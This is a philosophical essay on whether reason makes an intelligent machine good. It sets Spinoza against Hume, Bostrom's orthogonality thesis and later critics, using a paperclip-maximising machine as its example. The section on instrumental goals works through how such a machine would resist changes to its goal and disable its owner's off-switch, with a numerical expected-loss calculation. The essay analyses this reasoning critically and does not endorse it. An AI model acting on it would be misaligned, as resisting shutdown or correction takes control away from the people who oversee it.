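The LessWrong proposal also asks whether a language model has a body or a conatus at all. In one sense this is easy to answer, because according to Kober (cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Spinoza's system leaves no room for a distinction between natural and artificial things. On this reading, a port computer strives to persist as much as a tree does.

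It is harder to decide which thing is striving. In the definition that follows Part 2, Proposition 13, Spinoza says that several bodies form one individual when their movements keep a fixed relation to one another. He allows an individual to exchange its parts for others of the same nature, so the port machine would remain the same individual if engineers replaced its processors one at a time and kept the same pattern of activity. Two unconnected copies of its program, running in separate buildings, would seem to be two individuals, each striving to keep its own pattern going. This leaves open whether the task a programmer has given the machine also belongs to its essence.

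Even a stone has this sort of striving, so it doesn't make the machine any kinder. If the machine needs a lot of electricity, the striving could give it a reason to compete with people for the supply.

In the note to Proposition 13, Spinoza says that all individual things are "animated" in different degrees, because there is an idea in God of each of them, as there is of the human body. He then compares minds in two ways. A mind can perceive more things at once if its body can do and undergo more things at once, and it can understand more distinctly if its body's actions depend more on itself and less on other bodies. A thermostat registers one temperature and switches one heater, so it would have very little mind. A machine that watched every crane and ship in the port would do well by the first comparison, but less well by the second if people supplied its power, its instructions and most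 of its information. Human beings also depend on many other things, though, and Spinoza doesn't say how much dependence would rule out reason.

Spinoza's common notions, the ideas of properties that all bodies share, are not enough to show that the machine has reason. His proof that we understand these properties adequately assumes nothing about the human body except that it is a body. If the proof shows that a machine has an adequate idea of motion, it shows the same of a stone. Anyone who claims that the machine has reason therefore has to appeal to differences of degree between minds, and would need evidence about how the particular machine works.

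De Lucia Dahlbeck (2020), in *AI and Spinoza*, applies these doctrines to international negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. She argues that negotiators can't agree on what to do about them partly because both sides imagine artificial intelligence as perfectly rational. Some hope it will make up for human emotion, and others fear it because it has none. For Spinoza, she writes, every finite thing has a mind that works by the same principles as ours. Its ideas begin with the way other things affect it, so they are always a mixture of adequate and confused. Like a human mind, an artificial one would strive to persist and to understand, but would fall short of perfect rationality.

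De Lucia Dahlbeck writes about the law of weapons and doesn't claim that machines will be good. If she is right, no machine will ever be fully rational, so nobody can rely on the strong claim that a *fully* rational machine must be good. Her machines would also have something like passions, which Spinoza thinks set people against one another. But her premises establish less about the content of an artificial mind than she suggests. They apply to stones as well as to people, so we can't use them to determine whether a machine strives to understand in the way Clara does.

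De Lucia Dahlbeck also concludes that people's fear and hope about artificial intelligence endanger peace more than the technology appears to. Spinoza thinks that hope and fear show a lack of knowledge, but in the note to Part 4, Proposition 1, he observes that we sometimes fear an evil that is certainly coming, and stop fearing it when we hear false news. A frightened person may have a confused idea of a weapon and still be right to stay away from it. To compare the two dangers, we would need to know what the weapons can do as well as how people feel about them.

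Lisa Klaassen is less willing to compare machines with people. In Engelsberg Ideas' *What Kant and Spinoza can teach us about AI*, she recalls Spinoza's image of a stone that flies through the air and "would believe itself to be completely free" because it doesn't know what threw it. For Spinoza, freedom is understanding the causes that move us. Klaassen writes that AI systems are still closer to the stone, since they predict words without being aware of what determines their predictions. A machine that could trace those causes would be free in Spinoza's sense, as far as a machine can be.

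But Spinoza thinks most people are like the stone too. In the note to Part 2, Proposition 35, he says they believe themselves free because they are conscious of their actions and ignorant of the causes. So the comparison shows a difference of degree at most. A machine with more self-knowledge also wouldn't necessarily treat people better, and Klaassen doesn't say it would. The port machine might still want Clara's land after giving a complete and accurate account of how it came to want it.

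### Shared love without human emotions

Spinoza's second proof of Proposition 37 may look more promising for machines, because it relies on shared love and doesn't require people to be useful. If the port machine loved geometry as Clara does, it might also want Hendrik to love geometry.

But this proof relies on the imitation of the emotions, which Spinoza explains by a likeness between bodies. In Part 3, Proposition 27, he argues that when we imagine an outside body being affected, our idea involves a change in our own body. If the other body is like ours, the change in ours will be like the change in it. A few propositions later, he gives the example of children who laugh or cry simply because they see others doing so. Clara's throat tightens when Hendrik weeps, but the machine has no body like theirs to be changed in this way. It may be able to predict from his face that he is about to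 weep without feeling any sadness itself.

A defender might turn to emotions that do not depend on imitation. In Part 3, Proposition 58, Spinoza argues that a mind feels pleasure and desire just by understanding something and being aware of its own power. A machine that had adequate ideas could feel these without a body like ours. One of the desires he derives from reason is *generositas*, but he defines it as a desire of human beings to help other human beings. To show that a machine would have it too, the defender needs an argument that reason leads machines to help people, which the proof from shared love was supposed to provide.

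Engineers could try to build in the imitation of human emotions. The machine's concern for people would then come from its design, so it would not be evidence that reason leads to goodness. The engineers would also have to be selective. In the note to Part 3, Proposition 32, Spinoza says that the same feature of human nature that makes people merciful also makes them envious, because we come to want what we see others enjoying. A machine that imitated human emotions faithfully might pity Clara when she lost her house, but it might also want the house more because she was fond of it.

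A machine with no such emotions would not envy us, but it would not pity us either. According to De Lucia Dahlbeck, Human Rights Watch grants that autonomous weapons would not act from fear or anger, but objects that they would lack compassion, which it considers a key safeguard against the killing of civilians. Spinoza's view that a rational person can do without pity does not reassure us about such a machine, because nobody has shown that its reason would move it to help us.

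People might imitate the machine even if it didn't imitate them, as Spinoza's Adam imitated the animals merely because he believed they were like him. *Animal Affects* describes Spinoza as seeing closeness to animals as a source of danger, and suggests, with Donna Haraway, that it can also be a source of pleasure and power. Clara's neighbours could make Adam's mistake about a machine that talked like a person. If it seemed delighted with its new power station, they might grow fond of the power station too, while their grief at losing the street would not affect the machine.

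## A machine that makes paperclips: reason as the choice of means

The machine that ran the port of Amsterdam wanted Clara's land for a power station, and it could have wanted a power station for almost any purpose. Suppose its final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Spinoza would have to say that the machine is not led by reason, while those who think that reason only chooses means would say that it may be reasoning perfectly.

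### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume attacks the common opinion that people are virtuous so far as they follow reason and subdue their passions. He argues first that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We use it either to trace abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or to learn from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up an account only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Arithmetic affects his conduct only by guiding his judgement about causes and effects, which matters to him only because he already wants something. When we expect pleasure or pain from an object, we feel desire or aversion, and the feeling spreads to whatever would bring the object about. We use reason to find these connections. If we cared about neither the cause nor the effect,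 Hume writes, it wouldn't concern us in the least to know that one produced the other.

Hume infers that reason can't resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could hold a passion back, and reason can't produce one. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume's other argument is that a passion, unlike a belief, doesn't represent anything. His anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his being more than five feet tall does, so it can't contradict the truth. We may call a passion unreasonable only when it depends on belief in something that doesn't exist, or when we choose means that won't achieve our end. Even then the mistake lies in the judgement. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't. But a man need not be mistaken about anything to prefer the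 destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to accept total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. The example of the stranger shows that Hume isn't recommending selfishness.

The comparison with height is weak. If Clara is angry with Hendrik for slandering her, her anger is about him, whereas her height isn't about anybody. But a defender can keep the conclusion without the comparison, because Clara's wish for revenge doesn't describe the world as containing revenge and so can't be a false description.

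Like Hume, Spinoza holds that only an emotion can restrain an emotion (Part 4, Proposition 7). But in the proof he treats an emotion as an idea by which the mind affirms that its body has more or less force of existence than before. Such an idea can be confused, so he can call a passion a failure of understanding. Hume thinks the passion itself contains nothing that could be confused.

Hume can also explain why kindness sometimes seems to come from reason. Benevolence, love of life and kindness to children are often calm passions, which disturb us so little that we mistake them for reasoning. On his account, when Clara answers slander with an invitation to taste the wine, her calm benevolence is stronger than her resentment. A machine could reason as well as she does without any such passion, and it would send the invitation only if that served some other end.

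### Russell and Simon

Two centuries later, critics complained that Bertrand Russell overrated reason. In the preface to *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), he replies that the word has a perfectly clear meaning, "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve", and has nothing to do with the choice of ends. He endorses Hume's sentence calling reason the slave of the passions. If Russell wants to fly to New York, he can use reason to rule out the plane for Constantinople, but reason doesn't make him want to go to New York. He thinks an aim can be irrational only if nobody could achieve it. He remarks that burning passion leads the Count of Monte Cristo straight to the right means.

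Reason in this sense can still expose conflicts between ends. Russell describes a schoolmaster who enjoys caning boys and also wants to think of himself as benevolent, so he persuades himself that caning reforms them. Evidence that it doesn't would make it harder for him to satisfy both desires, but it wouldn't settle which one he should give up.

Russell also distinguishes desires that people can satisfy together from desires that conflict. A cotton grower and a manufacturer who makes cloth from his cotton can both get rich, but two candidates can't both become President. This resembles the difference between Euclid's proof and the loaf. Spinoza expects reason to lead people towards goods they can share, whereas Russell wants education and social institutions to encourage desires that fit together.

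The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* quotes Russell's admission that he couldn't refute the arguments for the subjectivity of values, yet couldn't believe that wanton cruelty was wrong only because he disliked it. His doubt was about whether values are subjective. Someone could believe that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and still use "reason" to mean only the choice of means.

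The economist Herbert Simon took the same view of reason. In a passage that Boris Smus quotes from *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), Simon calls reason "wholly instrumental", because at best we can use it to work out how to reach a goal, never which goal to pursue. According to the epigraph of Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024), we need both values to achieve and facts about the world before we can use reason to choose an action.

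In *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (IWP Books, 2022), Simon suggests the painful exercise of reading *Mein Kampf* analytically, as if preparing to debate Hitler. He chose a book that readers are unlikely to agree with, since agreement could make them less critical. Most readers, he says, would reject many of Hitler's "facts", including his explanation of Europe's economic troubles. But if a follower of Hitler dropped every false claim and kept his hatred, reason would, on Simon's view, help him plan. Spinoza would deny that such a follower could exist, because he thinks all hatred depends on inadequate ideas.

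### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extends this separation of means and ends to machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi, or to maximise the number of paperclips.

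Bostrom warns against judging possible minds by human ones. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. Even an alien would probably have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its young. A machine need not care about any of these, and Bostrom thinks one with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to build than one with human values.

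Bostrom writes "intelligence" instead of "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by the second word. His thesis therefore doesn't contradict Spinoza directly. Spinoza's tradesman could use a rule without understanding it, and a defender of Spinoza can likewise grant that a brilliant planner might want paperclips while denying that reason led it. But the defender then can't infer from a machine's skill that it is good. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Bostrom says it could be true even if some moral beliefs moved people by themselves, since an intelligent machine might never acquire those beliefs.

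He claims that such machines are *possible*. He says in a note that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal we like, including one that respects human beings. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) likewise stresses the words "could be" in his supposition that programmers could give a machine stable final goals that overrode everything else.

The thesis requires only that a highly intelligent but unkind machine could exist, so it could still be true if engineers built a thousand highly intelligent machines and every one turned out kind. One possible exception refutes the claim that an instrumentally rational machine *must* be good, but not the weaker claim that more intelligent machines are more *likely* to be good. To assess the weaker claim, we would need to know how people will build them.

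Lincoln Cannon thinks that even the possibility claim is too strong. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), he notes that Bostrom called the constraints on combining goals and intelligence "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word in his 2014 book. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a very complex goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Cannon argues that such constraints rule out vast numbers of combinations, and so defeat the thesis rather than qualify it. He is right if the thesis means that every level of intelligence can be combined with every goal. But these constraints don't rule out a machine that wants paperclips, because that goal is simple and doesn't require the machine to be stupid. Cannon also accepts that intelligent beings could differ in their goals much more than our experience of people and animals suggests.

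### Armstrong's arguments

Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence* (2012), concedes that the thesis is false taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He then defends this narrower thesis in three steps.

The first concerns what could exist in principle. Armstrong starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and says that it would pursue any goal it was given better than any other agent. A commenter on his draft objected that AIXI can maximise only a function of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so nobody could simply tell it to maximise the paperclips in the world. Armstrong accepted the correction. In his other argument, which doesn't depend on AIXI, a being of immense intelligence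 wants paperclips and tries to design an efficient machine that wants them too and is small enough to exist in our world. Anyone who says that no such machine can exist must say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail after working on it for a million years.

As Armstrong acknowledges, all these failures follow from one claim, that the machine is impossible. Someone with a good argument for that claim would accept them without embarrassment, however extreme they sound. The thought experiment puts the burden of proof on those who deny the thesis, and they have not yet produced such an argument.

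The second step concerns machines about as capable as people. Saints, serial killers and conceptual artists have had very different goals, and Armstrong argues that we could build a machine with a goal similar to any that a person has had. People also pursue goals they don't care about, for wages or at gunpoint, without becoming less intelligent. He suggests building a program that works under a similar threat. A simple part would measure progress towards the goal and threaten to erase the part that does the thinking. But the thinking part's only goal would still be to survive. It would make paperclips only until it found a way to disable the simple part, so this design is less stable than a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips.

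The third step concerns machines far more capable than people. Armstrong distinguishes the claim that such machines could not have certain goals from the claim that they would all end up with one of a few goals. People who expect intelligence to produce morality usually have the second claim in mind, which he calls convergence. It implies that designers who wanted a paperclip machine would fail however hard they tried, even if they knew that its goal might drift towards morality and worked to prevent it. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

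His best argument uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions, and does so accurately. A machine of human ability that wanted paperclips could list its possible actions, ask the oracle what each would lead to, and choose the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together the two would pursue paperclips with superhuman foresight. To reject this argument, someone would have to explain why the oracle couldn't exist, or why its forecasts would fail when the asker had the wrong goal. But what an action will cause doesn't seem to depend on the goal of whoever asks.

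Armstrong also offers what he calls a Bayesian version of the thesis. It holds that until we know how people will build superintelligent machines, we should assume that such a machine might have almost any goal. He expects the range of goals to narrow as we learn more, either to the goals designers choose or to particular ways of getting those goals wrong. Evidence from training real systems is therefore relevant to this version, though it can't refute the claim about what is possible.

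### The same sum for paperclips and patients

The mathematical version of instrumental rationality comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In a common modern form, their theory has four requirements for an agent's preferences.

1. Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
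3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that offers some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy such axioms acts as though it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility:

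EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is its utility. The agent multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds up the results. Better reasoning can make the agent's probabilities more accurate and help it think of more actions. None of the axioms specifies which outcomes have high utility.

Suppose one plan has a 0.9 chance of producing 1,000 units and otherwise produces nothing, while a bolder plan has a 0.5 chance of producing 2,000 and otherwise produces nothing. If every unit adds the same utility, the first plan is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and the second 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000, so the agent should choose the bolder plan. The calculation is the same whether the units are paperclips or cured patients. If a more intelligent agent discovers that the bolder plan really has only a 0.4 chance, its value falls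 to 800 and the agent should switch. The discovery changes which plan the agent should choose, but a machine whose goal was to make paperclips still has that goal.

A decent doctor might refuse a 50% risk of curing nobody. The axioms allow this, because the second thousand cures may add less utility than the first. If curing nobody has zero utility, the bolder plan is better only when U(2,000) is more than 1.8 times U(1,000). But a machine could be just as cautious about its paperclips, so caution isn't evidence of concern for patients.

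The formula shows that an agent can plan consistently and well without having an end that anyone would call good. The theorem doesn't show that reason is unable to criticise ends, because it starts from whatever preferences an agent has and tests whether they are consistent. A critic can accept it and still say that full rationality requires more. The theorem also doesn't show that real machines contain a utility function. Armstrong points out that neural networks and human beings don't keep their goals in a separate component.

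### Why the machine would protect its goal and itself

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that many kinds of advanced AI systems would share certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom develops the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, he remarks, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He instead calls these tendencies instrumental goals, which almost any intelligent agent would have reason to adopt.

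One of these is to keep its final goal. If engineers propose to make the paperclip machine want staples, it will judge the proposal by the goal it has now, not by how much it would enjoy staples later. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps that goal and might make none if it changes, so it has a strong reason to resist. Bostrom allows that an agent might still change its goal to win the trust of others, to save the resources needed to store a complicated goal, or because it already wanted to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

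The machine also has a reason to stay in operation. Suppose it makes 1,000 paperclips a day in a factory that will last another 1,000 days. If there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off permanently today, the expected loss is 200,000 paperclips. If disabling the switch would take work that could have produced 50,000 paperclips, the machine will disable it. A machine whose goal was to cure as many patients as possible would do the same if the figures were the same. But if the owner were going to replace the paperclip machine with one that made 1,500 a day, it would help him replace it.

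Bostrom expects many agents to seek resources too. A machine whose goal was to make just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring equipment to check that it had really made 32, as long as this didn't set back its goals. Knowledge and intelligence are usually useful, but not always. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

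Self-preservation is central to this argument, as it is to Spinoza's, but the machine preserves itself only as a means. In Part 4, Proposition 25, Spinoza denies that anyone strives to preserve his being for the sake of something else. The machine does so for the sake of paperclips, and will give itself up when that produces more of them. Spinoza moves from self-preservation to understanding, and from there to concern for others, because Clara can share what she understands without losing it. The machine never takes the first step, because it seeks knowledge only to make more paperclips. It also can't share its good with Hendrik without losing some of it, since any nails it leaves in his house can't be made into paperclips.

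However, the machine could share that good with another machine. Imagine two machines that each want as many paperclips as possible to exist, no matter who makes them. Neither gains by hindering the other, and each desires for the other the good it desires for itself, so they fit Spinoza's description of friends quite well. Yet together they would take Clara's house apart. Harmony between agents who share an end is not a sign of moral goodness unless that end includes the good of those outside the group.

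Bostrom suggests that for software, which can copy itself and move between computers, keeping the same goals may matter more to survival than keeping the same body. Spinoza makes a similar point about people in the note to Part 4, Proposition 39, where he mentions a Spanish poet who recovered from an illness but remembered so little of his past that he wouldn't believe he had written his own plays. Spinoza would hardly call him the same man, and sees no reason to think that a body dies only when it becomes a corpse. Someone might likewise say that changing the machine's goal to staples would destroy it, even if every processor kept running, but this would be true only if the goal belonged to the machine's nature.

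### Is the paperclip machine mad?

The best reply that Spinoza's defenders can make to the instrumental view also depends on whether it does. In the note where he calls greed a "species of madness" (Part 4, Proposition 44), Spinoza explains that our emotions usually involve one part of the body more than the rest, and can fix the mind on a single object so that it cannot think of others. People laugh at a lover who dreams of one woman day and night, and think him mad. They don't think this of a miser who cares only about money, because they find him harmful and hate him instead. Spinoza thinks the miser is mad all the same, and so is anyone ruled by ambition or lust. Such a passion can overpower everything else in a person (Proposition 6), because its strength depends on how powerful its outside cause is compared with that person (Proposition 5).

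Such a passion is bad for him, by the argument of Proposition 60, because it serves one overgrown part of the body and not the whole person. Spinoza contrasts this with mirth, a pleasure that affects all parts of the body equally and can never be excessive (Proposition 42). A desire that arises from reason can't be excessive either, because it follows from the person's own essence (Proposition 61). These propositions let Spinoza criticise an end in a way that Hume can't. He can say that a miser's end serves only part of him, even if the miser has no false beliefs about money and chooses his investments perfectly.

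A defender of Spinoza can say that the paperclip machine is like a miser who plans better, but must show that the programmed goal is like an outside cause that has taken the machine over, rather than part of its essence.

The programmers gave the machine its goal, but they also gave it its ability to reason, and a goal of curing patients would have come from them too. Clara's parents and teachers shaped her, and Spinoza doesn't conclude that nothing she does is her own. So where the goal came from can't settle whether it is the machine's own. It is more useful to ask what sustains the goal now. On Spinoza's account, the miser's greed gets its strength largely from the money. If the programmers retired and every paperclip in the world disappeared, the machine's goal would be as strong as before, which suggests that the goal is its own.

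If the goal does belong to the machine's essence, Spinoza's argument seems to imply that the desire to make paperclips couldn't be excessive, even if the machine covered the Earth in them, because the desire would follow from the machine's own nature. Since Spinoza equates virtue with the power to act from one's own nature, the machine would show more virtue the more paperclips it made. Proposition 60 wouldn't rule out the desire either. A miser may neglect his health and his friends, but the machine would look after its cameras, motors and memory because it needed them.

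The defender can answer that Proposition 61 covers only desires that arise from reason. For Spinoza, reason seeks to understand, so a desire for paperclips couldn't arise from it, and any machine with reason would also have understanding as an end. This answer is hard to sustain for the simplest design. Armstrong describes an agent whose utility function is separate from the part that works out how to maximise it, so engineers could replace one without changing the other. The goal in such a machine does look like something added from outside. But if the engineers removed it and put nothing in its place, the planner would have no basis for choosing any action over another, including study over idleness. A miser cured of greed still gets hungry, likes company and may become curious. This machine would have no such motives left, so Hume's account fits it better than Spinoza's. A machine whose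 goals and reasoning had developed together might be more like the miser, and its engineers might not be able to tell which kind they had built.

If madness is the inability to think of other things, as Spinoza's diagnosis has it, a mad machine should be narrow-minded and fairly easy to outwit. But a paperclip machine would have good reason to study metallurgy, economics and the habits of whoever controls its switch. It can attend to everything while valuing only one thing, as the Count of Monte Cristo does in pursuing his revenge. So even if we call the machine mad, we shouldn't expect it to be incompetent. Bostrom similarly says that a system may fall short of substantial normative standards and still have great influence on the world.

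### Korsgaard on the means-end principle

Some modern philosophers object to the instrumental view without relying on Spinoza. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard asks why people ought to take the means to their ends. Even those who doubt every other requirement of reason usually accept this principle, because it seems so modest.

Clara, for example, says she wants to save her teeth but won't go to the dentist. We could say that she is failing to take the means to her end, or that she wants to avoid the pain more than she wants to keep her teeth. If her end is whatever she wants most when she acts, the second description is always available. Apart from factual mistakes, she can then never violate the means-end principle, so it gives her no guidance. Rutherford had much the same worry about Spinoza's dictates of reason. To call Clara irrational, we have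 to say that saving her teeth is still her end even though her fear is now stronger, and that this end gives her a reason to go. Korsgaard concludes that the means-end principle can't stand alone, because anyone who accepts it must also accept that some ends have authority over what a person happens to want.

Hume could decline to call Clara irrational. He observes that people often knowingly act against their own interest, and he explains this by the strength of their different passions. For him, what we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones. On this reading, he describes how reasoning and desire produce action, and he doesn't need a rule requiring people to be consistent.

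A second reply is that Korsgaard's argument, even if correct, does not lead to morality. An agent may have to treat its end as giving it reasons, but a devoted stamp collector does that too. Korsgaard argues elsewhere that rational agents must value humanity, but that argument relies on further premises, and a defender of Spinoza's conclusion would have to show that they are true of machines.

The machine is a harder case for Korsgaard's objection than Clara is. A chess program chooses strong moves without regarding itself as obliged to win, and a paperclip machine could choose effective plans in the same way. If Korsgaard is right, perhaps we shouldn't call such a machine a rational agent, but that wouldn't change how many paperclips it makes.

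### Pain on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit tried to show that a preference can be irrational even without a mistake about facts or means. In a passage from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that Bostrom quotes, he imagines a man who cares about all his future pain and pleasure except what will fall on a Tuesday. When a Tuesday comes, the man minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would. Beforehand he doesn't care, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He doesn't believe that Tuesday's pain hurts less or that somebody else will feel it, and he has no other reason for his indifference.

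Parfit's man isn't unreasonable by Hume's test, since he has no false beliefs and may plan perfectly. Parfit thinks he is irrational, and many readers agree. Spinoza would agree too. In Part 4, Proposition 62, he argues that so far as the mind conceives things by reason, it is affected equally whether they are past, present or future. In Proposition 66 he adds that reason leads us to prefer a greater good in the future to a lesser one now. He explains in a note that people usually fail at this because they know little about how long things last and have to imagine it, and the imagination responds more strongly to what is present. But that explanation doesn't fit Parfit's man, who isn't short-sighted, since he prepares carefully for Wednesday.

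A defender of instrumental reason can find some fault with how his preferences work over time. Suppose he has a dental appointment on Wednesday, with an anaesthetic. On Monday he pays a guilder to move it to Tuesday without one, because the anaesthetic makes him slightly sick and he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain. On Tuesday, when the drilling starts, he pays another guilder to stop and come back on Wednesday for the original treatment. He has spent two guilders to end up with the appointment he started with, and has been in agony for a few moments as well. However, this criticism works only if the dentist agrees to both changes. Bostrom says something similar about inconsistent beliefs, which can make an agent lose money to a clever bookmaker but may do little harm if the agent never bets. If the dentist refuses to reschedule on Tuesday, the man suffers, and the defender has no further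 reason to call his preference a mistake.

Sharon Street defended the man against Parfit in 2009. She argued that he seems irrational largely because we picture an ordinary person with one strange gap in his concerns. If we imagine in detail a creature whose attitudes all fit together, it seems alien, and we are less sure that it is making an error. Bostrom takes no side. He needs only the claim that a man with this indifference could be highly intelligent, which Parfit's description already allows.

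Parfit's example seems to show that we can criticise a preference without finding a factual mistake behind it. But that criticism doesn't easily extend to the paperclip machine. The man treats two equal pains differently because of the day on which they occur, which is a poor reason. The machine values every paperclip equally, whatever the day or place. To condemn its end, we would have to say that paperclips aren't worth wanting for themselves, or that other things are worth wanting more.

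A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that a machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain level. Because philosophers dislike arbitrariness, the same ability might then lead it to reject arbitrary goals, perhaps until only the pursuit of pleasure and the avoidance of pain were left. Armstrong replied by asking why this should seem any more likely with "philosophical ability" than with "mathematical ability" in its place. Another commenter pointed out that a machine won't achieve its goal better by giving it up for a less arbitrary one.

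That is a good answer for a machine with a definite goal. The first commenter replied that people don't have definite goals, only tendencies and vaguely worded values, so they may have to use philosophy to work out what they want. A machine that started with similarly vague aims might have to do the same. But if it settled on pleasure as the only goal that wasn't arbitrary, it would still need a reason to count Clara's pleasure as well as its own.

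## A machine that knows what is right

The paperclip example leaves open how much the machine knows about ethics. The machine that runs the port of Amsterdam could reason about ethics better than any person. The city council might send it disputes about inheritance and poor relief, and its answers would be fairer and better argued than anyone else's. It could also explain exactly why it would be wrong to pull down Clara's house for a power station while she lives there. Several writers give reasons to expect that such a machine would leave the house alone.

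### Can a machine judge its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a paperclip machine use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that nobody could control the machine assumes that it has general intelligence, meaning more of the broad ability human beings have. The claim that it could still want paperclips relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, where "intelligence" means only skill at finding means. But human beings can also ask whether a goal is worth having. Müller and Cannon think even someone raised to count grains of sand could do this, so they see no reason why a machine with more general intelligence than ours could not.

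They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may likewise realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program that knows nothing beyond the board can't do this, but it can't take over the world either. (They grant that a purely instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.)

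Next, Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman Go program with a much wider view. It realises that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a program that can think of this could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the thoughts it can and can't have looks arbitrary to them.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that nobody needs to draw such a line. He accepts that the program can consider any claim that we can. But considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true, and a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the program will correctly conclude that keeping a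 promise is no better than breaking it when neither affects the game. If "better" means something else, such as "causing less suffering", the program may conclude that keeping the promise is better and still not be motivated to keep it.

For example, Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that stabbing a human being hurts, so the program should avoid it. The program needs to know that stabbing hurts, a fact about human bodies, to predict what people will do. But the conclusion that it should avoid stabbing them follows only if it has some reason not to hurt people, and general intelligence has not yet provided one.

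Müller and Cannon anticipate four objections to their argument: that the machine couldn't reflect on its goals, that it wouldn't, that it would never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the new ones. They think human experience counts against all four. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever we can. He rejects the last because by a machine's goal he means whatever it acts to bring about. He leaves open how often a machine would reflect on its final goal, but he expects it to change that goal only in unusual cases, such as when a stronger machine threatens to destroy its paperclips unless it does. Otherwise it would compare goals by its present goal, the only standard it has, and so would keep the goal of making paperclips.

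The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip machine couldn't recognize that preserving ecosystems was a worthier aim. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

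Even so, Müller and Cannon need a standard that doesn't come from the machine's present goal, and don't say where the machine would get it. People seldom notice this problem because they have many aims and have never ranked them. When Clara wonders whether to spend her life making money, she can judge money by her love of geometry and of her family. Häggström describes this flexibility as a symptom of confusion about what we ultimately want. If so, the confusion is useful, and a machine with equally mixed aims might revise them much as Clara does, though the result would depend on which aims it started with.

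In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung distinguishes being able to revise a goal from wanting to, which Müller and Cannon do not. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not moral reasoning, so the best moral philosopher might be a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. To the objection that people do revise their final goals, Dung replies that these goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to accept, because a prisoner on hunger strike may refuse food until she dies because she thinks a law is unjust. She is still hungry, but she does not act on her hunger. Dung's other answer is easier to defend. He suggests that goals and intelligence may depend on each other in human beings but not in machines.

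### Learning about people

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton suggests a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to what matters ethically, and he thinks the two might depend on each other in machines too. If engineers added morality to a finished intelligence, they could presumably remove it and leave the machine just as clever. But if a machine developed both abilities together, removing its morality might seriously damage its ability to solve problems.

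Railton bases this partly on how children learn. An infant depends on the people around her, so she has to learn to predict them. By nine months she can work out what someone is trying to do, and by about sixteen months she can relate means to goals. She may start by using her own mind as a guide to other minds, but she predicts people better once she realises they can want and believe things she doesn't. By the age of three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton suspects that they get this far through general-purpose learning, and that a machine might be able to do the same.

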